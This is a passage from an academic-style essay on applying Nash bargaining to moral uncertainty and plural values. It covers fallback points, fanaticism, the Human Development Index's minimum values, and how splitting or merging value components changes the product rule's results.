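The rat experiment is part of a migraine study, and neither theory ranks it above any of the other proposals. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories. If the experiment had never been proposed, the worst values would be 10 and 0. Cash transfers would then give the all-species theory no gain, leaflets would give the humans-only theory no gain, and eradicating the disease would give gains of 5 and 9, for a product of 45. No lottery gives a higher product, so Abdullah should fund the eradication.

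Once the rat experiment is on the list, the all-species theory's fallback drops to −50. Cash transfers now give gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600, while eradication gives 65 and 9, with a product of 585. Abdullah should therefore fund the cash transfers. He has switched to a proposal that is worse for animals because the list now includes an experiment that harms rats. Measured from −50, the all-species theory's gain is only 8 percent larger under eradication than under cash transfers, which isn't enough to justify a 10 percent smaller gain for the other theory.

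Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst values only from the Pareto frontier. The experiment isn't on the frontier, so the fallback stays at (10, 0) and Abdullah funds the eradication whether or not anyone proposes the experiment. They point out that the weighted sum needs a similar precaution if the agent scales the theories by their range of values. With the experiment included in the range, cash transfers score 1.86 and eradication scores 1.83. Without it, eradication scores 1.4 and cash transfers score 1.

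The restriction doesn't help when an option on the frontier disappears. Suppose the applicant withdraws the vegan leaflets, which Abdullah wasn't going to fund anyway. The lowest value on the frontier for the humans-only theory rises from 0 to 9, so the fallback becomes (10, 9). Cash transfers now offer the all-species theory no gain over the fallback, and eradication offers the humans-only theory none. The Nash solution is a fair coin toss between them. Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives was supposed to stop the removal of an unchosen option from changing the solution, but it assumes that the fallback stays fixed when the options change. An agent that recalculates the fallback from each new list of options loses much of the axiom's benefit.

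### Lotteries, inaction and default worlds

Under the "random dictator" fallback, the agent picks one component by lottery, with the weights as probabilities, and does whatever is best according to that component. For Abdullah this means an even chance of funding leaflets or cash transfers, which is worth 15 on the all-species theory and 5 on the other. The Nash solution is then a lottery that funds the eradication with probability 7/9 and the leaflets with probability 2/9. The rat experiment has no effect, because it isn't the best option on either theory.

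This fallback is undefined if two options tie as a component's favourite but differ in value on another component. It also rewards extreme favourites, much as bargaining between people can reward threats. Suppose another applicant proposes a project worth 20.1 on the all-species theory and −100 on the humans-only theory. The project narrowly becomes the all-species theory's favourite, and the fallback moves to (15.05, −45). The Nash solution is now to fund the vegan leaflets for certain, which is worth nothing on the humans-only theory.

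Lloyd raises a different objection in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. A banker has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 percent in one that favours future generations. If both theories are linear in money, the random dictator fallback leads her to split her donations 60 to 40. Now suppose the health theory's utility is the square root of the share that goes to health. By that theory's standard, a guaranteed 36 percent is as good as a 60 percent chance of everything, so settling for a small share is less of a loss. The Nash solution then gives health only about half the money with the random dictator fallback, and about 43 percent with the anti-utopia point as the fallback.

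Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect its share. This objection is strong if the square root represents only caution about gambles. But if the square root means that the first donations to health do far more good than later ones, half the money is a reasonable share, since it does about 71 percent of the good that the whole sum could do.

An agent could avoid calculating the fallback from its options by measuring gains from what happens if it does nothing. If making no grant is worth zero on both theories, Abdullah funds the eradication, and no new application can change his starting point. The results for his four original proposals are:

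| Disagreement point | Value on the two theories | What Abdullah funds |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of all four proposals | −50, 0 | Cash transfers |
| Worst on the Pareto frontier | 10, 0 | Eradication |
| Random dictator | 15, 5 | Eradication (7/9) or leaflets (2/9) |
| No grant | 0, 0 | Eradication |

Inaction is a suitable fallback for a donor deciding how to use spare money, but it works badly when one component already ranks the status quo highly. Suppose the credences are reversed in the case of the bystander who could push George in front of the trolley, so that a theory requiring the push has 90 percent and a theory forbidding it has 10 percent. Doing nothing is the best result on the forbidding theory, so any chance of a push would take that theory below its fallback, which gives it a complete veto despite its low credence. Using existing spending as the fallback has a similar effect,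 because the components that past decisions favoured keep their lead. If welfare already receives 0.6 of the budget and the rest is idle, an agent that gives welfare and wilderness equal weights will still divide the money 0.8 to 0.2.

Garrabrant's case for the product takes the zero points as given, and he describes them as an attempt to define a default world. He wants this world to be achievable, so that everyone can have at least zero utility at once. That would rule out the pair of 0.6 fallbacks, but many achievable worlds would remain. He suggests that a better understanding of boundaries might help to pick one, though he doesn't develop the idea. For people, the default might be a world in which nobody interferes with anyone else's body or property. It is hard to say what would count as interfering with a component of value, such as someone's love of wilderness.

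### Giving each theory its own money

Plant considers another fallback, in which the theory with the most credence overpowers the others. In the budget example, welfare would start the bargaining with the whole budget, and wilderness could gain only at welfare's expense. Plant replies that overpowering would usually be shortsighted, because the weaker theory could refuse to cooperate later. This reply works only if the weaker theory has something to withhold, so he supposes that each theory is entitled to a share of the agent's present and future time and money.

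Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this idea into a "moral marketplace". Each theory owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. If the theories can't improve on this by trading, the agent spends each share as its theory recommends. The fallback is therefore a proportional split. In the budget example, welfare, knowledge and wilderness start with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and have nothing to trade, so they end with the same shares. Lloyd's banker gives 60 percent to health whether or not the health theory is averse to risk.

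A trade is possible in their example of Jane, who is giving away her savings. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility initiative, a contraception initiative or a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. The values of a division are

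total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m.

If each theory spends its half separately, *f* and *c* are both 0.5 and the two initiatives cancel out. The result is worth zero on both theories, which is no better than wasting the money. The Nash product is therefore

(3m + 10(f − c)) × (3m − 10(f − c)) = 9m² − 100(f − c)².

It is highest when *m* is 1 and the other two are zero, so Jane should give everything to the malaria charity. Neither theory ranks that charity first, but each gains 3 from the trade.

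Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted product, so credences affect the result only through the share of the money allotted to each theory. If Jane has 60 percent credence in total utilitarianism, spending the shares separately is worth 2 on that theory and −2 on anti-natalism. The best deal then gives about 88 percent of the money to malaria and 12 percent to fertility.

Plant warns that very unequal resources could block this kind of trade. If one theory has £1,000 and its opponent has £1, the richer theory may do better by ignoring the opponent than by putting all its money into a compromise. On Jane's numbers, this is true of the complete compromise, but the theories could still make a smaller deal in which each moves £1 to malaria. The £1 that went to contraception would no longer cancel £1 of fertility spending, and each theory would gain 6.

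The marketplace protects a minor value better than a lottery does, since the value gets a certain tenth of the money instead of a one in ten chance of all of it. But this protection works only if the money can be divided. For indivisible choices such as the trolley case, Kaczmarek and colleagues' first proposal was the credence-weighted lottery. The fallback is then the random dictator again, which gives the same advantage to a theory whose favourite option is terrible for the others.

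The marketplace also assumes that influence should be proportional to credence, which someone who favours the weighted sum will deny. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead look for whichever fallback leads to satisfactory advice. Lloyd resists this and derives the fallback from the idea that each theory should have a fair share of the resources. If an agent picks a fallback because it likes the resulting choices, it can't cite the Nash rule as independent support for those choices. Starting from fair shares avoids this circularity, but only for an agent that has a reason to think its values are owed shares.

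### How a theory with 1 percent credence can take over

One attraction of the product is that it limits "fanaticism", in which a very unlikely theory determines what to do because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so if she maximizes a weighted sum, even a small credence that they suffer leads her to spend almost all her time and money on them.

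Because the product doesn't depend on units, the theory that values insects gets no extra influence from their number. If Heiyau has 1 percent credence in that theory, utilities are linear in money, and the fallback is each theory's worst result, insects get 1 percent of her budget.

Philosophers disagree about whether resisting fanaticism is an advantage. Defenders of fanaticism point out that expected utility theory also tends toward it when the uncertainty is about ordinary facts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids fanaticism must be "timid", meaning that even vast increases in a payoff do not outweigh tiny reductions in its probability.

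Plant answers with two cases. In the first, someone can either save a life for certain or take a one in a million chance of saving a billion lives. In the second, the alternative to saving the life is a guaranteed religious conversion, which is worth a billion lives according to a religion that the person thinks has a one in a million chance of being true. Plant thinks it is reasonable to take the gamble in the first case but a mistake to choose the conversion in the second. The standard Nash rule can distinguish these cases because it averages over factual uncertainty in the ordinary way and multiplies only across theories.

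But a badly chosen fallback can bring fanaticism back. Suppose the agent must choose between options A and B, or a lottery over them. A theory with 99 percent credence values A at 1 and B at 0, while a theory with 1 percent credence values A at 0 and B at 1. Let the fallback be −*F* on the first theory and 0 on the second. If the agent chooses A with probability *t*, its logarithmic score is

0.99 log(t + F) + 0.01 log(1 − t).

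At the best lottery, a small increase in *t* adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second, so 0.99/(*t* + *F*) = 0.01/(1 − *t*). This gives

t = 0.99 − 0.01F.

Each one-unit drop in the first theory's fallback therefore lowers the probability of A by one percentage point. With a fallback of zero, the agent chooses A 99 percent of the time. At −49 it is equally likely to choose A or B, and at −99 or below it always chooses B, although it has only 1 percent credence in the theory that favours B.

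The same calculation works for other utilities. Write *u₁* and *u₂* for the utilities on the two theories, *d₁* and *d₂* for the fallbacks, and *w₁* and *w₂* for the weights, and suppose that B is above both fallbacks. The agent chooses B for certain when

w₂/w₁ ≥ [(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) / (u₁(B) − d₁)] × [(u₂(B) − d₂) / (u₂(B) − u₂(A))].

The first fraction is what the 99 percent theory loses under B divided by what it still gains over its fallback. If the fallback is catastrophic, B already avoids nearly all of the catastrophe, so moving from B to A increases the theory's gain by only a tiny percentage. With a fallback of −99, raising the probability of A from 0 to 1 percent increases the first theory's gain by about 0.01 percent and reduces the second's by 1 percent. These changes cancel when the theories are weighted 99 to 1.

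In a negotiation between people, a party facing ruin if the talks fail will predictably accept poor terms, because the other side can exploit the danger. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this explanation doesn't make the result less troubling when the parties are moral theories. There are no real talks that could fail, so there is no reason for a theory to lose influence because the agent has picked an imaginary fallback that is terrible on that theory.

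The anti-utopia point over all options makes this quite likely. Most agents could do something monstrous. The worse such an act is on a theory, the lower that theory's fallback and the less influence the theory has over every ordinary choice. Using only options on the Pareto frontier removes monstrous acts that no theory favours. But if the 1 percent theory favours one, the act stays on the frontier, and the random dictator fallback is affected too. A 1 percent chance of an act worth −10,000 on the other theory lowers that theory's fallback by about 100 units, enough to reverse the choice between A and B.

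### Minimum values in the Human Development Index

Since 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has ranked countries using a product with hand-picked minimum values. Its Human Development Index combines health, education and income, and previously used their ordinary average. Under the current method, described in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), each component gets a score between 0 and 1, and the index is the geometric mean of the three scores. The health score is life expectancy minus 20 years, divided by 65 years. The income score is calculated the same way but using logarithms, with a minimum of $100 per person and a maximum of $75,000.

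The minimums serve as fallbacks. UNDP calls them "natural zeros" and gives a reason for each. The minimum for life expectancy is 20 years because no country in the 20th century had a lower one. The minimum for schooling is zero because societies can survive without formal education. The income minimum is low because official data miss much of what people in very poor economies produce for themselves. The maximums for health and income matter much less. For countries below the maximums, changing one multiplies every index by the same number and does not change their ranking.

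UNDP had to deal with zeros when it adjusted the index for inequality within countries. It measures inequality in schooling as the percentage by which the geometric mean of people's years of schooling falls below the ordinary mean, but a single person with no schooling makes the geometric mean zero. So it adds one year to everyone's schooling first. If half the population has eight years and the other half none, measured inequality is then 40 percent instead of 100 percent. Adding six months would have made it 54 percent.

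Martin Ravallion's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) calculated how much extra income would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in a country's index. For the 2010 index, the amount was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, $5.51 in Liberia, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while average income was 460 times higher. If a policy had raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened life expectancy by a year, the country's index would have risen. Ravallion found that the switch to a geometric mean had lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries.

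The formula shows why. An extra year of life is worth

income × log(income ÷ minimum income) ÷ (life expectancy − 20),

using natural logarithms. As income approaches its minimum, the logarithm approaches zero and takes the value of life with it. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the minimum used in 2010, so even a few cents were a large proportional gain. The same strong pull near the fallback keeps wilderness from getting nothing in the budget example.

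The result is therefore very sensitive to the minimum income. In a country with an income of $110 and a life expectancy of 50, a year of life is worth about $0.35 if the minimum is $100 and $2.89 if it is $50. Most poor countries today are well above the minimum. In Benin, which UNDP uses as its worked example, income is $3,806 and life expectancy is 60.8 years, so a year is worth about $339 under the formula, or 9 percent of average income. It would be worth about $388 under an ordinary average with the same minimums and maximums.

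*What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a post from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), defends the change by arguing that improvements should count for more in whatever a country lacks most, such as health after an HIV epidemic. Under the old average, the importance of health didn't depend on how healthy a country already was. The post adds that critics should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions. A rejoinder, NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), holds the data constant and finds that the new formula alone considerably lowers the index for low-scoring countries, which are disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa. It recommends reconsidering what properties the index should have, especially its trade-offs. Because income is one of the three components, the index implies a rate of exchange between income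 and years of life, even if nobody calculates it.

The argument from scarcity is sound, but it applies to income as well as health. When a country is short of both, the minimums largely determine which shortage counts as worse. In a post for the World Bank, Ravallion (2011) wrote that if UNDP really thought economic growth was the overriding issue for Zimbabwe, it should argue for that openly. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) calls Ravallion's criticism compelling.

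In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion also found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposed an alternative. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that Ravallion's alternative has more sensible trade-offs but the official index ranks countries more sensibly. He traces both problems to specific axioms and shows how to build an index that avoids both problems.

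## How components are counted, split and merged

The Human Development Index gives equal weights to health, education and income, although education combines two measures, the years of schooling adults have had and the years children starting school can expect. If UNDP counted these separately and weighted all four components equally, education would have half of the total weight instead of a third. Any agent that multiplies its values together must similarly decide what counts as one value, and that decision can change the Nash solution even when what the agent cares about stays the same.

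### Copies of the same component

Suppose welfare and wilderness have equal weights and fallbacks of zero, so that each gets half of a budget of 1. Now suppose the agent's list includes welfare twice, perhaps under two names, and all three entries have a weight of 1/3. Money spent on welfare counts for both of its entries. If welfare's share is *x*, the agent therefore maximizes

x^(1/3) × x^(1/3) × (1 − x)^(1/3) = x^(2/3) × (1 − x)^(1/3).

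Welfare gets 2/3 of the budget and wilderness gets 1/3. With nine entries for welfare, wilderness would get only a tenth.

If the clones share welfare's original weight, nothing changes, because xᵃ × xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ. Weights of 0.3 and 0.2 on two copies have the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence. They count it as an advantage of Nash bargaining over "my favourite theory", the rule that a morally uncertain person should follow the theory she finds most credible. Under that rule, someone with 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a Kantian theory should follow utilitarianism. But if she distinguishes two versions of utilitarianism that always recommend the same acts, and has 30 percent credence in each, she should follow the Kantian theory instead. The Nash product selects the same option in both cases.

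Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, used copies to explain unequal weights. He proved that a two-person solution satisfies all of Nash's axioms except symmetry exactly when it results from applying the equal-weight rule to copies of the two people. For the three-way budget, the agent can likewise imagine six identical advocates for welfare, three for knowledge and one for wilderness, and multiply all ten gains without weights. If the shares are *x*, *y* and *z*, the product is x⁶y³z, and its tenth root is the Nash product with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With enough copies, the agent can approximate any other weights as closely as it likes.

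Thinking of a value's weight as its number of advocates makes the weight easier to picture, but it doesn't determine how many advocates each value should have. An agent that already has weights can use clone independence to avoid counting welfare twice, but if it sets weights by counting the entries on its list, each duplicate entry gives that value more influence.

In the moral marketplace of Kaczmarek and colleagues, splitting a theory into identical copies can change the result, because the gains from trade are multiplied without weights. When Jane was evenly split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, she gave everything to malaria nets, for a gain of 3 on each theory. Suppose she lists total utilitarianism as ten identical theories with 5 percent credence each. Together they are still allotted half the money, so the fallback doesn't change. But the unweighted product now includes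 total utilitarianism's gain ten times, and the product is highest when about 17 percent of the money goes to the fertility initiative and the rest to malaria nets. Total utilitarianism's gain rises to about 4.2, while anti-natalism's falls to about 0.8. Jane can prevent this by also using her credences as exponents on the gains.

Near-duplicates are harder to handle, because the algebra covers only components with identical utility functions. Suppose an agent gives equal weights to health, happiness and wilderness. Suppose also that a dollar spent on health does 90 percent as much for happiness as a dollar spent on happiness, and vice versa. Health and happiness together then get two thirds of the budget, just as exact copies would. If the agent instead decides that they are one concern and gives them half the weight in total, they get half the budget. The two results differ by a sixth of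 the budget, and clone independence doesn't determine which is right.

### Splitting one value into several

Splitting a component into parts that are satisfied by different things can change the solution, even if the parts' weights add up to the original weight. Garrabrant shows this with his example of the person torn between saving the world (weight 2/3) and playing video games (weight 1/3).

The person makes a plan for five possible worlds before finding out which one is real. An hour of work does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. Let *pᵢ* be the share of time that the person spends working in world *i*. The good done is proportional to

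S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅,

and the total time left for games is G = 5 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅). The person maximizes S^(2/3) × G^(1/3).

Moving a little time from games to work in world *i* changes the logarithm of this product at a rate of 2*i*/(3*S*) − 1/(3*G*), which is positive when *i* is greater than *S*/(2*G*). If the person works all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and never in worlds 1 and 2, *S* is 12 and *G* is 2, so the threshold is 3. Work is then worth more than games in worlds 4 and 5, less in worlds 1 and 2, and the same in world 3, so this split maximizes the product.

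As in Jenny's case, combining the choices allows a trade. Working two thirds of the time in every world would give an *S* of 10 and a *G* of about 1.67, so the plan is better for both desires.

But if world 5 turns out to be the real one, the person never plays. Garrabrant objects that the desire to play video games is local. It is a desire to play in this world, and time for games in some other world doesn't make up for having none here. The desire to save the world may be different, since an altruist can care just as much about other worlds. He therefore replaces the single leisure component with five, one for each world, and gives each a weight of 1/15 and a utility of 1 − *pᵢ*. The person now maximizes

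S^(10/15) × (1 − p₁)^(1/15) × … × (1 − p₅)^(1/15).

At the best plan, a small shift between work and games in any world leaves the product unchanged, so 10*i*/*S* = 1/(1 − *pᵢ*), and the share of time for games in world *i* is *S*/(10*i*). Since an hour of work is worth *i* in world *i*, games reduce the good produced by *S*/10 units in each world and by *S*/2 across all five. Working full-time in every world would produce 15 units, so *S* = 15 − *S*/2, which gives *S* = 10. Games then take up 1/*i* of the time in world *i*.

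If the person also splits the desire to save the world into five local desires, each with a weight of 2/15, the solution is to work two thirds of the time in every world. The table shows the share of time spent working under each list.

| Components on the list | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for work, one for games | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One for work, five for games | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
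| Five for work, five for games | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Work has two thirds of the total weight in every row, so the differences come entirely from how the person divides the two desires.

Garrabrant supports the split with a thought experiment. He imagines asking the part of himself that likes games, before it knows which world is real, whether it would prefer more play concentrated in a few worlds or less play spread evenly. He thinks it would choose the even spread. But diminishing returns within a single component could also produce that preference. If the value of play in each world is the square root of the time spent on it, one leisure component with a weight of 1/3 leads to work shares of about 0, 0.64, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.94. This leaves some play in world 5, but less than a third as much as with five components. To justify five components, the person has to believe that play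 in one world doesn't compensate at all for a lack of play in another, which is a stronger claim than disliking an uneven spread.

Splitting can also give part of a value a veto. Suppose the fallback is to do nothing, and a proposed dam would flood a valley but pay for a larger nature reserve elsewhere. If the valley loses 1 and the reserve gains 3, a single wilderness component gains 2, so the agent can consider the dam. If the valley is its own component, the dam leaves it below its fallback, so the rule excludes the dam however much the reserve gains. If every meadow were a separate component, harm to any one of them would exclude a project, so the agent could build very little.

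### The joint-bargaining paradox

Bargainers can weaken their position by merging, as John Harsanyi noted in 1977. Suppose three people with equal weights and linear utilities divide a dollar, and nobody gets anything unless all three agree. Each gets a third. If two of them merge and bargain as one party, the two equal parties each get half, which leaves a quarter for each member of the merged pair. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox. The result is surprising because people often form unions and cartels to bargain better.

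Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, accept this result and extend the Nash solution by treating a group as an institution whose preferences combine those of its members. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, give the formula, which raises each person's gain to the power of 1 divided by the size of their group. In the example, the exponent is 1 for the person who bargains alone and ½ for each member of the pair, so the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼. The paper also proves that five more general solutions from the literature reduce to this formula in bargaining problems, so the paradox isn't peculiar to one model.

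Chae and Heidhues add that forming a group can benefit its members when bargaining isn't "pure", meaning that some of the parties can achieve something without the others. For example, a pair that could secure 0.2 each without the third person would also get half of the remaining 0.6, giving each member 0.35, slightly more than a third.

*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) starts from Chae and Heidhues's explanation of the paradox, which is that two people who merge exchange two "rights to talk" for one, and this helps the outsider. In Vidal-Puga's model, each group agrees on a proposal, and a random draw decides which group's proposal goes to the others for approval. The pair loses by merging if every group has the same chance in the draw. If a group's chance is proportional to its size, the pair gets two thirds of the dollar,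 so each person gets a third, as before the merger.

The paper also applies this rule to other economists' example of three people bargaining with incomplete information. Two of them can expect about 1.135 each if they bargain separately. Merging lowers this to 1.125 if all groups have the same chance, but raises it to about 1.167 if a group's chance depends on its size. The journal version, Vidal-Puga (2012), shows that the paradox disappears in all "convex" games, in which a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

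But the axioms don't require power to be proportional to size. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, use a consistency condition and several others to derive a family of rules in which a group with *c* members has bargaining power proportional to *c*^*α*, where *α* can be any number from zero up. The merged pair gets half of the dollar when *α* is 0, two thirds when it is 1, and four fifths when it is 2, which makes merging profitable. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, model two groups whose members must ratify any deal. They find that a group's total share doesn't depend on its size, but increases with the majority it needs for ratification. How much a group's size should matter therefore depends on the bargaining procedure, which an agent weighing its own values doesn't have.

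Counting members also lets a group gain by adding someone who contributes nothing. Suppose two people can share a dollar only if both agree, so each gets half. One of them then forms a group with a third person who has nothing to contribute. Under Vidal-Puga's formula, the new group gets two thirds of the dollar, with 7/12 of the dollar going to the original bargainer and 1/12 to the newcomer. Vidal-Puga argues that someone who contributes nothing may still have bargaining power. That may be true of people, but it would be absurd for an agent to give welfare more money because it had added an empty entry to welfare's group.

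### When merging makes no difference

An agent that fixes its weights in advance doesn't face the paradox when utilities are linear. If two components with weights of 1/3 each merge and keep their combined weight of 2/3, they still get two thirds of the dollar. But the agent also has to choose a utility function for the merged component.

Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* gives an example in which merging two people can change their combined share. Three people with equal weights divide a dollar. The first person's utility equals their share, and each of the others has a utility equal to the square root of their share. The Nash solution gives them ½, ¼ and ¼. The second and third people could instead send one representative, whose utility is the square root of the pair's money. If the representative has the same weight as the first person, the pair gets only a third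 of the dollar. If the representative has the pair's combined weight, they get half, as before. With the combined weight and a linear utility function, they would get two thirds.

Imai shows that people could exploit this. The pair could sign a contract that gives one member 0.6 times the square of the pair's total and the other member the rest. The first of these payments has a square root that is proportional to the pair's total, so its recipient now bargains as if their utility were linear. Both members do better, with about 0.27 and 0.40 of the dollar. (Imai uses a multiplier of 0.25 instead of 0.6 and concludes that both members gain, but that would leave one of them with only a ninth of the dollar.)

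Two conditions are enough to make a merger harmless. The merged component's weight must equal the sum of its members' weights, and its gain must be the weighted geometric mean of their gains. If the members have gains *g* and *h* and weights *a* and *b*, then

(g^(a/(a+b)) × h^(b/(a+b)))^(a+b) = gᵃ × hᵇ,

so the full product is the same before and after the merger. Read from right to left, the equation also shows when it is harmless to split a component.

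Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a similar result about combining probabilities. They represent an agent, such as a person or a neural network, by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes. To combine several agents, they take the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescale the results to sum to 1. Replacing one agent with several others leaves the combination unchanged if the new agents' weights add up to the old agent's weight and their combined probabilities match the old agent's.

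### A sum inside a product

Many broad values don't meet the condition on gains, because people think of them as sums of narrower values. Suppose knowledge and pleasure have equal weights, and the utility of pleasure is 0.6 times the money spent on comfort plus 0.4 times the money spent on art. The Nash solution gives half the budget to pleasure. Within that half, every dollar moved from art to comfort raises the utility of pleasure by 0.2, so all of it goes to comfort and none to art.

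If the agent lists the three values separately, with weights of 0.5 for knowledge, 0.3 for comfort and 0.2 for art, art gets a fifth of the budget. It would get the same share if pleasure's utility were comfort^0.6 × art^0.4, because the combined product would have the same exponents. But if the agent adds within pleasure and multiplies only between pleasure and knowledge, art has almost as little protection as if it weren't on the list.

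Multiplying only within pleasure doesn't protect art either. Suppose pleasure's utility is comfort^0.6 × art^0.4, but the agent adds it to the utility of knowledge with equal weights. Spending the whole budget on pleasure yields at most 0.51, while spending it on knowledge yields 1, so the agent spends everything on knowledge and nothing on comfort or art. The Nash product protects art only if the agent multiplies at every level where art competes with something else.

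The Human Development Index combines a sum with a product. UNDP takes the ordinary average of the two schooling scores, then multiplies that average by the health and income scores. A country that scored 0 for adults' schooling and 0.8 for children's would get 0.4 for education, whereas the geometric mean of the two scores would be zero. Similarly, multiplying across moral theories guards against neglecting any of the theories, but not against neglecting some of the people they are about. If one of the theories adds up everyone's welfare, all of its share of the money can go to the people whose welfare is cheapest to improve.

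Grouping can also change the weights. Suppose an agent gives equal weights to human values and natural values, then divides the human half equally among welfare, knowledge and art. Wilderness is the only natural value, so it gets half of the budget. It would have got a quarter if the agent had weighted all four values equally. By grouping the values first, the agent has in effect applied Chae and Heidhues's formula to a group of three and a group of one.

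### What could settle the list

For moral uncertainty, credences are the obvious source of weights. They automatically satisfy one of the two conditions, because the credences in a theory's incompatible versions add up to the credence in the theory. But they don't determine whether to average or multiply across those versions. The standard Nash rule averages across factual doubts and multiplies across moral ones.

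Suppose a donor has 90 percent credence in a theory that counts only humans and 10 percent in a theory that counts every animal that can suffer. On the animal theory, a dollar spent on chickens does 4 units of good. A dollar spent on shrimp does 10 units if shrimp can suffer and none if they can't, and she thinks these are equally likely. If whether shrimp can suffer is a question of fact, a dollar spent on shrimp is worth 5 units on the animal theory, so all of that theory's tenth of the money goes to shrimp.

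She might instead be sure what happens in a shrimp's nervous system but unsure whether it counts morally as suffering. She then has 5 percent credence in each of two animal theories. Spending on chickens does good under both, while spending on shrimp does good under only one. The Nash solution now gives about 8.3 percent of the money to chickens and 1.7 percent to shrimp. Most of the animal money has moved from shrimp to chickens because she treated the same doubt as moral rather than empirical.

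Another approach is to identify an agent's separate psychological drives and treat each as a component. This requires evidence about the agent's inner workings. Lee and colleagues prove that, in their framework, any agent that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be represented as a combination of any number of distinct parts. For example, an agent that gives two outcomes equal probabilities could consist of two equally weighted parts, one giving them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent and the other 20 and 80 percent. The parts' probabilities could equally well be 90 and 10 percent and 10 and 90 percent. One can't tell from the combined probabilities which division is real. Even if someone found the true drives, their strength might be a poor guide to the weights they should get. A smoker's craving for cigarettes strongly affects what the smoker does, but the smoker may think it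 deserves no weight.

Garrabrant's video game example suggests a way to decide whether a desire should be a separate component, which is to ask whether that part of the agent would accept the trade. In world 1 of his second plan, the person does no work to save the world, but the altruistic part would accept this because the plan does more good in the other worlds. In world 5 of the first plan, the person plays no games, and playing in worlds 1 and 2 doesn't satisfy the desire to play in world 5. He takes this as a sign that the first plan exploits a local desire, which should be its own component.

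The same test applies to art. If the agent thinks enough extra comfort makes up for having no art, the sum correctly describes its idea of pleasure, and the agent has no reason to object when art gets nothing. If no amount of comfort would make up for the loss, the agent should list art separately. This test is a better guide than the number of names on the list because it depends directly on the agent's values.

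However, the agent can apply the test only to parts it has already identified, and if it looks for small enough parts, it will always find one that loses. For example, the desire to play video games tonight loses if the agent plays tomorrow instead. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about groups, noting that a person's goals may fit well with those of a hard-working team even though the person's desire to sleep doesn't. If any such desire were enough to rule out a plan, few plans would be left. The agent has to decide which desires it can reasonably override for the sake of others, which is much the same problem as deciding how to weigh its values in the first place.

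Describing its existing values more precisely sometimes helps an agent more than adding new ones. Suppose welfare and wilderness have equal weights, and the agent at first thinks the northern and southern halves of a region matter equally for each. Whatever one component gains, the other loses, so each gets half of what it could have had. The agent then realizes that 90 percent of the region's wilderness value is in the northern forests and 90 percent of its welfare value is in the southern farmland. Protecting the north and farming the south would give each component 90 percent. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that when two parties both refine their values, zero-sum conflicts typically become ones in which both can gain, and the Nash bargain improves for both. This kind of refinement changes the utility functions but not the number of components or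 their weights.

### How robust the product is

Clone independence makes the Nash rule more robust than "my favourite theory", but the plain weighted sum is more robust than either. If knowledge and pleasure have equal weights and pleasure is 0.6 comfort plus 0.4 art, the agent maximizes 0.5 × knowledge + 0.3 × comfort + 0.2 × art whether or not it groups comfort with art. As long as the units stay the same and the parts inherit their weights, no regrouping changes the total. With the weighted sum, the person with the video games would make the same plan for the five worlds under all three lists.

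The sum loses this advantage if the agent has no common unit and rescales each component to run from 0 to 1. If pleasure is one component, rescaling makes a budget spent on comfort worth as much as one spent on knowledge. If the agent splits pleasure into comfort and art, the budget spent on knowledge is worth more. The sum therefore has the advantage only for an agent that already knows how much a unit of one value is worth in units of another. Any other agent's choices will depend on how it groups the components.

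## What the product rule cannot protect

The Nash product combines only the utility functions it is given, however the agent groups its values. If a component of value is left out or measured wrongly, multiplying instead of adding doesn't correct the error. The rule can also give a component far more than it deserves.

### A component missing from the list

Leaving a component off the list has the same effect as giving it an exponent of zero. Any positive number raised to the power of zero is 1, so if wilderness is left off, the product stays the same however little wilderness gets.

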